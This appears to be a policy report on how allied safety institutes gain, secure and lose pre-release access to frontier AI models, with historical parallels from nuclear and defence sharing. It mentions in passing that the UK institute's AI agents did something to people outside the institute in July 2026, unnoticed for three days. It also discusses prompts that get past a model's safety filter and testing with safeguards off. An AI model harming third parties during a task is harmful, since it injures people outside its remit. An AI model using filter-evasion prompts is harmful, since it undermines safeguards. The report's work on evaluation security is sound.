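European researchers disagreed about what the EU should do next. Some wanted joint investment in European models, but Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos. He proposed securing access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. His approach is closer to what a testing agency needs, because a European model would not help it examine an American one. But a US export ban would override a contract with a developer,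 so access would then depend mainly on the trade threats.

On 10 September the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The AI Office's new powers had taken effect more than five weeks earlier and may have strengthened the EU's bargaining position, but the end of the export controls explains the access at least as well. ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1. An EU official conceded to AFP that access could be delayed again, according to ZDFheute.

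The access also went to ENISA, which can warn companies about a model's hacking skills, rather than to the AI Office, which is responsible for checking that developers follow the Act. CMS, citing Politico, wrote that it was unclear whether the AI Office had received access to Mythos.

### Documented access outside the UK and US

Much less is publicly known about Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and India. None of the six seems to have received an unreleased American model through the memoranda and joint exercises described earlier, and none was among the first recipients of Mythos in April.

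In the table, "none found" means the memoranda, joint exercises and press reports described so far contain no case. A developer's system card could still record a test that nobody announced elsewhere.

| Country or agency | Model | Date | Depth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (agency not named) | GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 2026 | Not public | Investor.bg |
| EU (ENISA) | GPT-6 Astra | By 10 September 2026 | Not public | Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* |
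| EU (ENISA) | Mythos 5 | By 10 September 2026 | Not public | Business Standard |
| Japan | None found before release; open-weight models in a joint exercise | February 2025 | Open weights | Vij and colleagues |
| Canada | None found; marked answers and analysed transcripts in joint exercises | From February 2025 | No model access documented | Vij and colleagues; UK AISI |
| Australia | None found before release; open-weight models in joint exercises | From February 2025 | Open weights | Vij and colleagues; UK AISI |
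| South Korea | None found before release; an unnamed closed-weight agent in a joint exercise | After February 2025 | Repeated runs, probably of a commercial product | The network's agent exercise |
| Singapore | None found before release; open-weight models in a joint exercise | February 2025 | Open weights | Vij and colleagues |
| India | None found | – | – | – |

The EU entries give little detail about the quality of access. ENISA might have a version of Mythos 5 with its cyber filters off, as the UK institute did in July, or it might have only the access an ordinary Glasswing partner gets. A week after GPT-6 Astra launched, AFP reported that ENISA had access to it, but did not say whether that access began before the launch, as the UK institute's did.

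EU law would do little to fill the gaps in the lower rows. If the Commission obtained a developer's business secrets in formal proceedings, its own regulation would generally stop it from disclosing them. Japan or Canada might receive a summary but could not count on receiving scores and transcripts.

### Is there a ranking of allies?

In 2026, American organisations generally got access to the Mythos models first, followed by the UK institute and then, about five months later, ENISA. No other allied institute is known to have had access. This order did not hold for Mythos 5.1, which no organisation outside the United States received at first, whatever its record as a partner. The order is also less clear for OpenAI's models, because both the UK institute and ENISA had GPT-6 Astra by early September.

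The UK institute had tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and could start quickly, while ENISA was negotiating its terms for the first time and lost several weeks to the export controls. A developer with no preference among allies could have produced this order by working first with the team it already knew, so the order does not show that anyone preferred Britain to the EU.

No government or developer is known to have a stated policy of ranking allies. In June an unnamed official dismissed the idea of an exemption even for a G7 ally. That and the reluctance CNBC's sources described suggest a simpler division between Americans and everyone else. The lists of approved Mythos users named organisations rather than countries, so an institute in Tokyo or Ottawa had no published criteria to meet if it wanted a place.

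## How can limits be enforced, and what can be taken back?

A developer's options for enforcing limits on a tester's access depend mostly on where the testing happens. Testers can reach the model through the developer's remote interface, work in its offices, run their tests inside a sealed computing environment, or keep a copy of the weights on their own machines. The developer has the most control in the first two cases and the least in the last.

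### The developer's remote interface

Most outside testing of closed models seems to happen on the developer's own servers, so the developer can disable a tester's account within minutes, wherever the tester is.

If each tester has a named account instead of a log-in shared across the institute, the developer can remove one person without stopping the others and see whose session produced an odd request. A tester's purpose is harder to check than her identity. Her question about nerve agents may be worded exactly like a criminal's, so the prompt alone doesn't show whether she is keeping to her brief. To check this, the developer and the institute can agree on a test plan beforehand and compare the records with it afterwards.

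A tester's program proves that it has permission by sending a credential, usually a long string of characters, with each request. If a credential is valid for a year, someone who finds a copy in an old file could use it until the year is up, a risk listed in RUSI's matrix as access persistence. Credentials that expire after an hour reduce this risk, and they let the developer end access by refusing to issue another. Short lifetimes are inconvenient in long tests, though. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on the UK institute's hardest network took 15.4 hours, so the program would have to renew an hour-long credential 15 times, and one failed renewal could spoil the run.

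A query limit reduces the damage if someone steals a credential. The developer can base the limit on the test plan. For example, if the plan calls for a hundred runs of 73 million tokens each, or 7.3 billion in total, a cap of 9 billion would let the testers repeat some failed runs but would stop a thief from using the model indefinitely.

Someone also has to vet the testers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) suggests that national authorities, such as safety institutes, certify or accredit outside evaluators. That could work for private firms, but it doesn't settle who would vet an institute's own staff. An American developer, for example, would have to trust British security checks or ask for its own. The institute could list its vetted testers and their nationalities, which would at least avoid the problem Anthropic had in June 2026, when it could not tell which of its users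 were foreign.

An audit log records who sent what and when. Both sides can use it to reconstruct an incident afterwards, but it helps during an incident only if somebody is watching it. In July 2026, the UK institute took three days to notice what its agents were doing to people outside the institute.

### The developer's offices

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models.

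Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a team from METR access to its internal systems. The six team members have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies. METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

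Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic plans three tiers of evaluator, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower work and need the company's approval to publish.

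The terms of OpenAI's November agreements differ by assessor. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". Transluce will have staff on site for six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Zvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes Apollo's publishing rules. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

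Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves individual team members and chooses which staff they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the criticism. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as ITPro notes, so its work is closer to consultancy than inspection.

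Hosting evaluators on site is probably the safest way for a developer to give outsiders deep access. The developer owns the laptops, the building and the logs, and it can end a visit by disabling a pass. It can also limit evaluators' time and scope. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in on site at OpenAI had two days at first and eventually six. Their agreed scope excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

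An allied institute that wanted the same arrangement would have to send foreign nationals to work in the United States, where a ban like that of June 2026 would still cover them. It would have an advantage over some private evaluators because it has no commercial ties to the companies it tests, although its government may. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, its first named embedded evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

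### When the developer can see the test

Testers who use a developer's servers or laptops reveal their questions to the developer. Encrypting the prompts in transit does not prevent this. Anthropic has explained that it handles prompts in readable form on two servers, the one that receives them and the one that runs the model. If the prompts later get into the training data, deliberately or by accident, the next model may do well on the test because it was trained on the questions.

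Test data from ordinary benchmarks is known to leak into models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study as finding strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models, and another as finding that leaks inflate scores, more so in larger models. Neither study shows that a developer has trained on a safety institute's confidential tests.

Sometimes an institute wants the developer to train on its findings, as OpenAI did when it retrained its classifiers in 2025. But once the institute hands over its prompts, it can no longer use them to judge whether a fix works in general.

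Suppose testers have 200 prompts that get past a filter. They give the developer 100 and withhold the rest. After retraining, three of the disclosed prompts still work, as do 60 of the withheld ones. The developer has mostly taught the filter to recognise the disclosed prompts, and the testers know this only because they withheld the others. But the testers found all 200 by trying them on the developer's servers, so if the developer keeps logs, it already has the withheld prompts too.

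Developers have mostly protected the confidentiality of external tests by promising not to look at their contents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that external evaluations use "zero-data-retention settings", which prevent the company from storing the content. The same document reproduces a commitment, apparently from the EU's code of practice, that signatories will not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' permission. The European Commission can go further in its own evaluations and order that such logging be turned off.

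An institute can't easily check such a promise from outside. Zero retention also removes the most useful part of the audit log, so if someone steals a tester's credential, the developer can't find out what the thief asked. As a compromise, the developer could record who used the model, when and how much, while the institute keeps the only record of the content.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a similar system for business customers, which guards against misuse but stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The company planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open-source language model in sealed hardware to monitor a customer's traffic. The developer could look only for dangers on an agreed list, which the customer could verify. A safety institute would have to choose that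 list carefully, because a monitor that looked for questions about weapons would flag most of the institute's work. A monitor that looked for departures from the test plan could be useful.

### A secure enclave

Enclave-based testing replaces some of these promises with hardware. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment in which the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. This is also called confidential computing. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. It also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running, which users compare with the fingerprint they expect before sending any data, a check called attestation. Users still have to trust the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not to collude against them.

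That protects a single customer from its cloud provider. In an evaluation, two parties also want to hide things from each other, so Trask and colleagues add a procedure:

1. The developer or the evaluator launches the enclave and pays for it.
2. Both check the signed fingerprint.
3. If necessary, each supplies a mock version of its model or test, so that the other can write code to fit it.
4. Both upload their real material and code. They may black out secret parts of the code, and a program checks that these parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
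5. Once both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and sends the result to whichever party they have chosen, or to both.

The party that launched the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power. Either party can block a new computation by refusing to approve it.

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a first trial in 2024 with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the data, computing and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. At that pace, an institute that revised its code ten times would spend about four and a half hours getting approvals. OpenMined, the nonprofit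 that develops the software, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial protected no real secrets.

The 2026 pilot protected a real model and real test prompts. Google DeepMind put its Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model into an enclave on Google's cloud, with a single NVIDIA H100 processor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a private nonprofit, tested it with prompts from the AILuminate benchmark that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

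According to MINT Research, AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so the only public result is that the method worked. Singapore tested a proprietary American model without showing Google the questions, but Google had released the model a year earlier, so the pilot did not involve pre-release access.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues are more cautious about how far an outsider could verify this:

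- Google's model used proprietary code that the team could not fully inspect or restrict to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

An evaluator in this pilot therefore still had to trust Google somewhat, though probably less than if Google had only promised not to keep logs.

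The method also has to work on much larger models. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 H100 processors working together, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Frontier AI Auditing* said in January 2026 that confidential evaluation needed significant efficiency improvements before it could suit frontier models. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, citing NVIDIA, and think legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. Their pilot doesn't show whether the method is efficient enough for frontier models, because it used a small model on one processor.

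NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced joint research by the US center and OpenMined on evaluations in which the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, for instance for national security reasons. Even with a better enclave, however, the White House could still cut off an allied institute's access, because a developer barred from supplying a model to foreigners would not upload it.

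### The institute's own machines

An institute that holds the weights can decide who uses them, keep the only logs and hide its tests from the developer completely. The developer cannot end the access itself and has to ask the institute to delete the files.

Evaluators routinely get the weights of open-weight models, but very rarely those of closed ones. Trask and colleagues know of no external evaluator that has received readable frontier weights so that it could protect a benchmark. They write that developers do give direct access for some high-stakes tests, but mostly to evaluators with very close ties to them, such as their own employees.

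An institute could reduce the risk of a leak by keeping the weights on machines with no internet connection, in a room that two people must open together. The developer could inspect the room and watch staff wipe the disks, but it could not prove that nobody had made another copy. It also could not recall a leaked copy, as Meta found when LLaMA's weights leaked.

A mixed arrangement might suit both sides better. The institute would hold encrypted weights, which its machines could decrypt only inside an enclave, using a key that the developer renewed each day. If the developer stopped renewing the key, the files would become unreadable. The institute could keep its tests private. The developer would need great confidence in the hardware, and US officials might still treat encrypted weights in London as an export.

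### What can be withdrawn?

| What the developer or institute shared | How to withdraw it | How fast | What the recipient keeps | Can anyone verify deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Disable accounts and cancel credentials | Minutes | Saved answers and its own logs | The developer can confirm that requests have stopped, but not what the institute has saved |
| Weights in readable form | Ask for deletion or collect the disks | Days | Possibly copies | Only on disks that someone inspects |
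| Weights inside an enclave | Stop the enclave or refuse the next key | Minutes | Results already sent out | Mostly, if the hardware works as designed |
| Documents | Close the shared folder and ask for copies back | Minutes for the folder, days for copies | Downloads, printouts and notes | Only for files that never left the folder |
| Scores | Ask the recipient not to use or publish them | At once, if the recipient agrees | The numbers, which are easy to remember | No |
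| Transcripts | Ask for deletion, including from backups | Days or weeks | Quotations in drafts, and possibly forgotten copies | Partly, by inspecting known storage |
| Methods | Ask for the files back | Days | The idea behind the test | No |
| Staff knowledge | No way to withdraw it; confidentiality duties can limit its use | Never | Whatever people remember | No |

A developer can cut off an institute's access within minutes, but it can't make testers forget what they have learned. A tester who knows that a filter misses a certain kind of request will still know it after her account closes. A confidentiality agreement strongly discourages her from disclosing this but can't prevent it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes "cool off periods" among its protocols, presumably because an assessor who went straight to a rival would take that knowledge with them.

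Some of this knowledge loses value quickly, because the developer can fix the filter and a new model may make the old one's scores uninteresting. Test methods stay useful longer because they may also work on the next model.

Deleting transcripts destroys the evidence for an institute's findings, so nobody can check whether its testers scored the runs correctly. An institute might also have a legal duty to preserve government records. It would then have to seal the transcripts instead of deleting them, and the developer would have to accept that a copy still exists.

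### An invented suspension, from day 0 to day 30

Suppose eight testers at an allied institute are using a developer's remote interface to test an unreleased model with its safeguards off. They have planned 60 runs of a hacking task. The model has succeeded in nine of the 34 finished runs, and six more are under way when the developer sees one tester's credential in use on a machine it doesn't recognise.

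- **Day 0:** The developer cancels all eight testers' credentials and phones its contact at the institute. The six running tests stop. The institute saves the partial transcripts and deletes nothing, because both sides will need the evidence.
- **Day 1:** The testers had found a weakness in the model's filter the week before but had not yet reported it. They report it now, through a secure channel that does not depend on the suspended accounts. The suspension has not made the weakness any less dangerous.
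- **Day 3:** The institute finds that a tester had moved her program to a new server without registering it. She broke the rules, but no outsider had used the credential. The institute's logs match the developer's record of the requests.
- **Day 7:** The institute moves its transcripts to offline storage under two named custodians. It deletes its copies of the developer's documents about the filter and signs a statement to that effect. The developer has closed the shared folder but has to take the institute's word about the copies.
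- **Day 12:** The institute sends the developer a draft report on the completed runs and asks it to correct factual errors. It does not give the draft to any ally.
- **Day 20:** The two sides agree on conditions for return. Each tester gets a new named account with a physical security key, credentials last one hour, and only registered machines can connect. Two testers start a trial with the safeguards on.
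- **Day 30:** The trial has gone well, and the developer restores safeguards-off access for all eight testers.

In the draft results, nine of the 34 completed runs succeeded. That is 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 43%. If all 60 runs had finished with about the same success rate, the interval would have been roughly 17% to 39%, so the institute has lost only a modest amount of precision.

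The six interrupted runs are a bigger problem. If the model usually takes longer to succeed than to fail, a higher share of them than of the completed runs would probably have succeeded. Counting all six as failures gives a success rate of 9 in 40, or about 23%, while counting them all as successes gives 15 in 40, or about 38%. To report the result honestly, the institute would give both rates and explain why the runs stopped.

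On day 30 the testers may be unable to finish the original experiment. If the developer has updated the model since day 0, the testers cannot combine 26 new runs with the 34 old ones and treat the total as one result. They would have to start again or report the two versions separately. If the developer had launched the model on day 25, the suspension would have used up all the testers' remaining pre-release time, although nobody had revoked their access.

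These testers could at least find and fix the cause. If the developer had suspended them at the White House's request, as reportedly happened to the UK institute in September 2026, they might still have had no access on day 30 even if they had secured every account and machine by day 7.

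## What do earlier cases of sharing secrets with allies show?

The US government stopped sharing most atomic secrets with Britain in 1946, cut defence ties with New Zealand in the mid-1980s, removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019 and paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025. By contrast, in 2024 it freed most military exports to Australia and Britain from licensing. Five cases, all involving the US, are too few to prove a rule, but an institute that has lost access to an AI model can learn something from how the allied governments responded.

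### Britain and the bomb, 1946 to 1958

British, Canadian and American scientists worked together on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill recorded that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. In November 1945 their successors, Truman and Attlee, signed a statement with Canada's prime minister in favour of "full and effective cooperation".

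Attlee and Truman soon disagreed about what the phrase meant, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memo of about 1953. Attlee thought it entitled Britain to help with its plutonium reactors. Truman replied that it covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Google DeepMind's promise of "priority technical access" could be disputed in the same way.

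The *Atomic Energy Act* of August 1946, often called the McMahon Act, barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. An American who passed restricted data to Britain to help it could go to prison for 20 years. The Act formally allowed exchanges to resume, but Britain could not meet the condition alone, because no single country could create worldwide safeguards.

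In January 1947 British ministers decided to build their own bomb, and they tested it in October 1952. The British government's fact sheet *The History of the UK's Nuclear Weapons Programme* presents this decision as a consequence of the 1946 McMahon Act. But *What's the Context?* (2022), by the government's historians, says that ministers had leaned towards a British bomb since August 1945, and that scientists returning from the wartime project brought home knowledge that Congress could not take back. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, turned out to be a Soviet agent, which made the Americans doubt that Britain could keep secrets.

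Britain and the United States never stopped cooperating completely, because both needed uranium ore. From July 1946 they split new supplies equally, which left Britain with more than it could use and the United States with too little. In November 1947 US officials decided to reopen talks, mainly to get more ore. The two sides reached an arrangement in January 1948, 17 months after the Act. The Americans got most of the ore, and the two sides exchanged information in nine areas. Arneson conceded that the United States shared less than Britain wanted.

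Washington then widened access in steps:

- **1951:** In *Public Law 235* (1951), Congress allowed the sharing of data on reactors and fissionable materials if the recipient's security standards were adequate. Weapon design stayed off limits.
- **1953:** President Eisenhower approved a policy, set out in Lay's *Disclosure of Atomic Information to Allied Countries* (1953), of telling selected allies about weapons' effects and planned battlefield use, but not their design or the size of the stockpile. Officials assumed that the rate of leakage to the Soviet Union would be "very high" and chose the categories with that in mind.
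- **1958:** Congress allowed exchanges of weapons data with an ally that had itself made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. The condition is still in force, in the part of the U.S. Code that includes *Access to Restricted Data*.

Britain had begun testing hydrogen bombs in 1957, so it met the 1958 condition. The United States resumed full help only after Britain had shown that it could develop nuclear weapons without it. The two countries signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after Congress changed the law.

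The *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1959) is far more precise than anything an AI institute is known to have signed. Neither government may let its security standards fall below those in force when the treaty took effect, or normally pass the other's secrets to a third country without permission. Either can end the exchange of information on its own, but only at the end of the first ten years or of a later five-year term, and with a year's notice.

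Even so, the treaty does not give Britain a right to any particular secret, because each government shares only what it judges safe and useful. A 2024 amendment removed the treaty's last expiry date. The Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* says that the two governments also updated the terms that protect shared information if the treaty ends, and that they will settle disagreements only by consulting each other.

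### New Zealand's ban on nuclear ships

A Labour government took office in New Zealand in 1984 and refused entry to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* explains that this effectively shut out the whole US fleet, because the US Navy never confirmed or denied whether a ship carried nuclear weapons. Early in 1985 New Zealand turned away the destroyer USS Buchanan.

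Accounts differ on what the United States then stopped. The Wilson Center writes that Washington ended all joint naval exercises and intelligence sharing. But *Nuclear-free New Zealand*, from the encyclopedia Te Ara, reports that New Zealand's signals intelligence agency kept working with its American, British, Canadian and Australian partners, and opened a new interception station in 1989. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, a hostile paper from the time of the dispute, refers more narrowly to the loss of *military* intelligence agreements. Washington most likely cut military intelligence and left the signals network in place.

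The date of the formal break in ANZUS, a 1951 defence treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States, is also uncertain. ADST, an American organisation that collects diplomats' recollections, writes that the United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand on 17 September 1986. Te Ara's *Second cold war* places the suspension after New Zealand wrote its ban into law in 1987. An abstract by the scholar Amy Catalinac, reproduced by Pearls and Irritations, gives 1985.

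The practical cuts had started by April 1985, when the retiring US ambassador to Australia said of New Zealand, "We have cut them out of some things", according to NZPA-AAP's *N.Z. 'friend, but A.N.Z.U.S. ally no longer'*. He added that New Zealand could rejoin if it let the ships in again.

New Zealand therefore knew the condition for its return and chose not to meet it. The International Churchill Society writes that New Zealand's governments spent the next 25 years trying to regain roughly their original position without giving up the ban. The United States had meanwhile taken nuclear weapons off its surface ships, which left less to dispute. New Zealand ended up with an informal partnership.

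### Turkey and the F-35

Turkey was helping to build the F-35 and planned to buy it. In 2017 it agreed to buy a Russian air-defence system, the S-400, for $2.5 billion. US officials feared that Russia could use the system to learn too much about the jet's stealth features.

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program in stages. Goodwin's *Cancels F-35 Sale to Turkey* describes weeks of warnings, during which the Americans had already taken Turkish pilots out of F-35 training. The first S-400 parts arrived on 12 July 2019, and Washington announced Turkey's removal five days later. According to RFE/RL's *U.S. Removing NATO Ally Turkey From Stealth Fighter Jet Program* (2019), the Pentagon said the other F-35 partners agreed with the decision to suspend Turkey and begin removing it formally, so the suspension in this case was the first stage of a revocation.

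The US removed Turkey from the F-35 program in 2019 over a Russian missile deal, though Turkey remained a NATO member. Turkey lost the 100 aircraft it had on order, AIN (2019) reported, and more than $9 billion of expected work on over 900 parts, according to Israel Hayom's *US boots Turkey off F-35 program over Russian missile deal* (2019). The Pentagon expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on other suppliers (Defense Daily, *Turkey Officially Removed From F-35 Program*). Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, planned to finish the separation by March 2020 and called the removal "a specific response to a specific action" (DW, *US removes Turkey from F-35 program*).

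Turkey called the alleged danger to the F-35 jets baseless. In its *Press Release Regarding the U.S.'s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019), the Turkish foreign ministry complained that the United States had never answered its proposal for a working group that would include NATO. Such a group might not have changed the decision, but it could have examined the technical claim behind it.

### Ukraine's week without US intelligence

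On 5 March 2025 CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine, along with military aid. According to Rickleton's *US Hits Pause On Intelligence-Sharing With Ukraine* (2025), he said the reason was that President Trump doubted the Ukrainian president's commitment to peace. Ratcliffe did not accuse Ukraine of leaking anything.

It is unclear how complete the pause was. Rickleton wrote that Washington had "restricted" sharing. Okrainec wrote in *U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Ukraine Suspension and Restoration* (2025) that Washington had paused all sharing, starting on 3 March.

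The two governments met in Saudi Arabia on 11 March. The Independent's *US ends pause on intelligence and security assistance to Ukraine* quotes their joint statement, in which Ukraine said it was ready to accept a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did too, and the United States promised to lift the pause immediately. The next day the US director of national intelligence confirmed that sharing had resumed, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US resumes sharing intelligence with Ukraine, Gabbard confirms* (2025). The promise to restore access came six to eight days after the pause began, depending on the start date used. The United States required only Ukraine's consent and did not wait for Russia's answer.

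### The AUKUS exemption

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Exporters of American weapons and military technology normally need a licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. Congress provided for an exemption covering the two allies in section 1343 of its 2024 defence act, as Crowell & Moring explain in *DDTC Publishes ITAR Amendments to Implement the AUKUS Exemption* (2024).

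Australia and the United Kingdom had to align their export controls with the American ones and offer the United States a comparable exemption before the AUKUS exemption could take effect, according to Thomson Reuters' *Key updates on International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (2024). The State Department decided that they had done so and put the exemption into effect on 1 September 2024, four months after proposing it. The final version followed on 30 December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Department of State publishes final rule finalizing AUKUS defense trade ITAR exemption* (2026).

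The exemption applies only between "authorized users" in the three countries, according to the National Law Review's *DDTC Issues Long-Awaited Rule Implementing AUKUS* (2024), and it excludes a list of items. The State Department created a faster process for some of the exports that still need a licence, which it set out in its amendment to the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024). Officials also widened an exemption for transfers within an organisation to include some staff with dual nationality, according to Miller's *ITAR Interim Final Rule Creates New Exemption for Certain Countries* (2024).

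None of this protected British users from the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department imposed that ban under separate export rules. *Major Export Controls Revisions and the AUKUS Trilateral Security Partnership* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2024) reports that the department had also relaxed those rules in April 2024. An ally can therefore have generally favourable terms and still suddenly lose access to a particular product.

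### The cases side by side

| Case | Legal instrument | Trigger | What stopped or changed | What continued | Time to restoration | What the ally did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | Act of Congress; later a treaty | US wish to keep control of atomic secrets | Most exchange of atomic information | Joint allocation of uranium ore | 17 months for limited exchange, 12 years for weapons data | Built its own bomb and traded ore |
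| New Zealand, from 1985 | Suspension of duties under a treaty | Ban on nuclear ships | Joint exercises, military intelligence, security guarantee | Signals intelligence, according to Te Ara | About 25 years, and then only informally | Kept the ban and expanded its signals stations |
| Turkey, 2019 | White House and Pentagon decision | Delivery of the Russian S-400 | Aircraft, pilot training, parts contracts | NATO membership | No return planned in 2019 | Protested and proposed a working group |
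| Ukraine, 2025 | Executive decision, reversed in a joint statement | Trump's doubts about Ukraine's commitment to peace | Some or all intelligence, and military aid | Unclear | 6 to 8 days | Accepted a ceasefire proposal |
| Australia and Britain, 2024 | Act of Congress and export regulations | AUKUS partnership | Licences for most military exports | Licences for excluded items | Not a withdrawal; in force four months after the proposal | Aligned their export laws |

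### Which features recur?

Each time the United States widened access under a law or treaty, in 1951, 1958 and 2024, it required equivalent security rules. An allied institute can prepare by, for example, vetting its staff and securing its machines in advance. But good security does not guarantee access. New Zealand and Ukraine lost theirs over policy disputes, and better security would not have prevented this.

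Contributing something in return seems to help an ally most when the supplier can't easily replace it. The Americans resumed talks in 1947 because Britain held uranium they needed. New Zealand ran its own stations for the signals network, which seems to have survived the dispute over ships. Turkey made over 900 parts of the F-35, but the United States could find other suppliers for a fraction of what Turkey stood to lose. An institute's contribution is probably as replaceable as Turkey's unless its tests find problems that others miss, as the UK institute's tests did with GPT-6 Astra.

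Most of the cut-offs were partial. Britain and the United States were still jointly allocating ore at the low point of 1946 and 1947. Turkey stayed in NATO after its cut-off. Both AI withdrawals of 2026 were also partial, since they covered only new models. An institute that loses one kind of access can therefore reasonably ask to keep the others.

Only Britain clearly built a substitute for what the United States withheld. New Zealand's new station added to its capabilities but operated as part of the existing network. Ukraine regained access to US intelligence too soon to have built a replacement. Even Britain's case does not show that the cut-off led it to build a substitute, because it had announced large plutonium reactors before Congress passed the McMahon Act, which restricted nuclear sharing.

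The legal form of a withdrawal may also affect how long it lasts. The president could restore intelligence sharing with Ukraine at once, and the controls on Anthropic's models, also an executive decision, lasted 18 days. Britain had to wait for Congress to amend a statute. The stakes in these cases differed too much to isolate the effect of legal form, but a ban written into law would be harder to lift than one imposed by a letter from the commerce secretary.

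### How far does the analogy hold?

One difference between nuclear technology and frontier AI models is who owns them. Under the McMahon Act, a US government commission owned all fissionable material in the country and almost all the plants that made it, so the government could promise allies what it already owned. A treaty like the Mutual Defence Agreement could commit the US government not to block a British test of a frontier model, but companies own these models, so Anthropic or OpenAI would still have to agree to the test unless American law compelled them. The AUKUS exemption is a closer parallel because it removes the need for a licence but does not oblige any company to sell.

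Frontier models also change much faster than weapons. Britain could wait 12 years because atomic weapons data was still valuable in 1958. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks after Mythos 5, and at that pace 12 years would cover about 50 releases. Short suspensions therefore matter more. If an institute has two weeks with an unreleased model, a pause as long as Ukraine's would take about half its testing time. The treaty's long notice periods would protect an institute well if they applied to actual access, but the treaty still lets each government withhold any particular item.

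Remote use makes access easier to give and to withdraw. In 1953 the officials who advised on atomic disclosure thought controls on materials and equipment were more dependable than controls on information and ideas. A model that stays on its developer's servers is easier to control than either, so the fear of leaks that limited atomic sharing is a weaker reason to refuse an ally queries than to refuse it the weights. But the ally is also more vulnerable to being cut off, because an institute's findings about one model lose much of their value when the next arrives, whereas what Britain's scientists knew in 1946 stayed useful for years. The closest parallel is Ukraine's dependence on intelligence that Washington could stop sharing at will.

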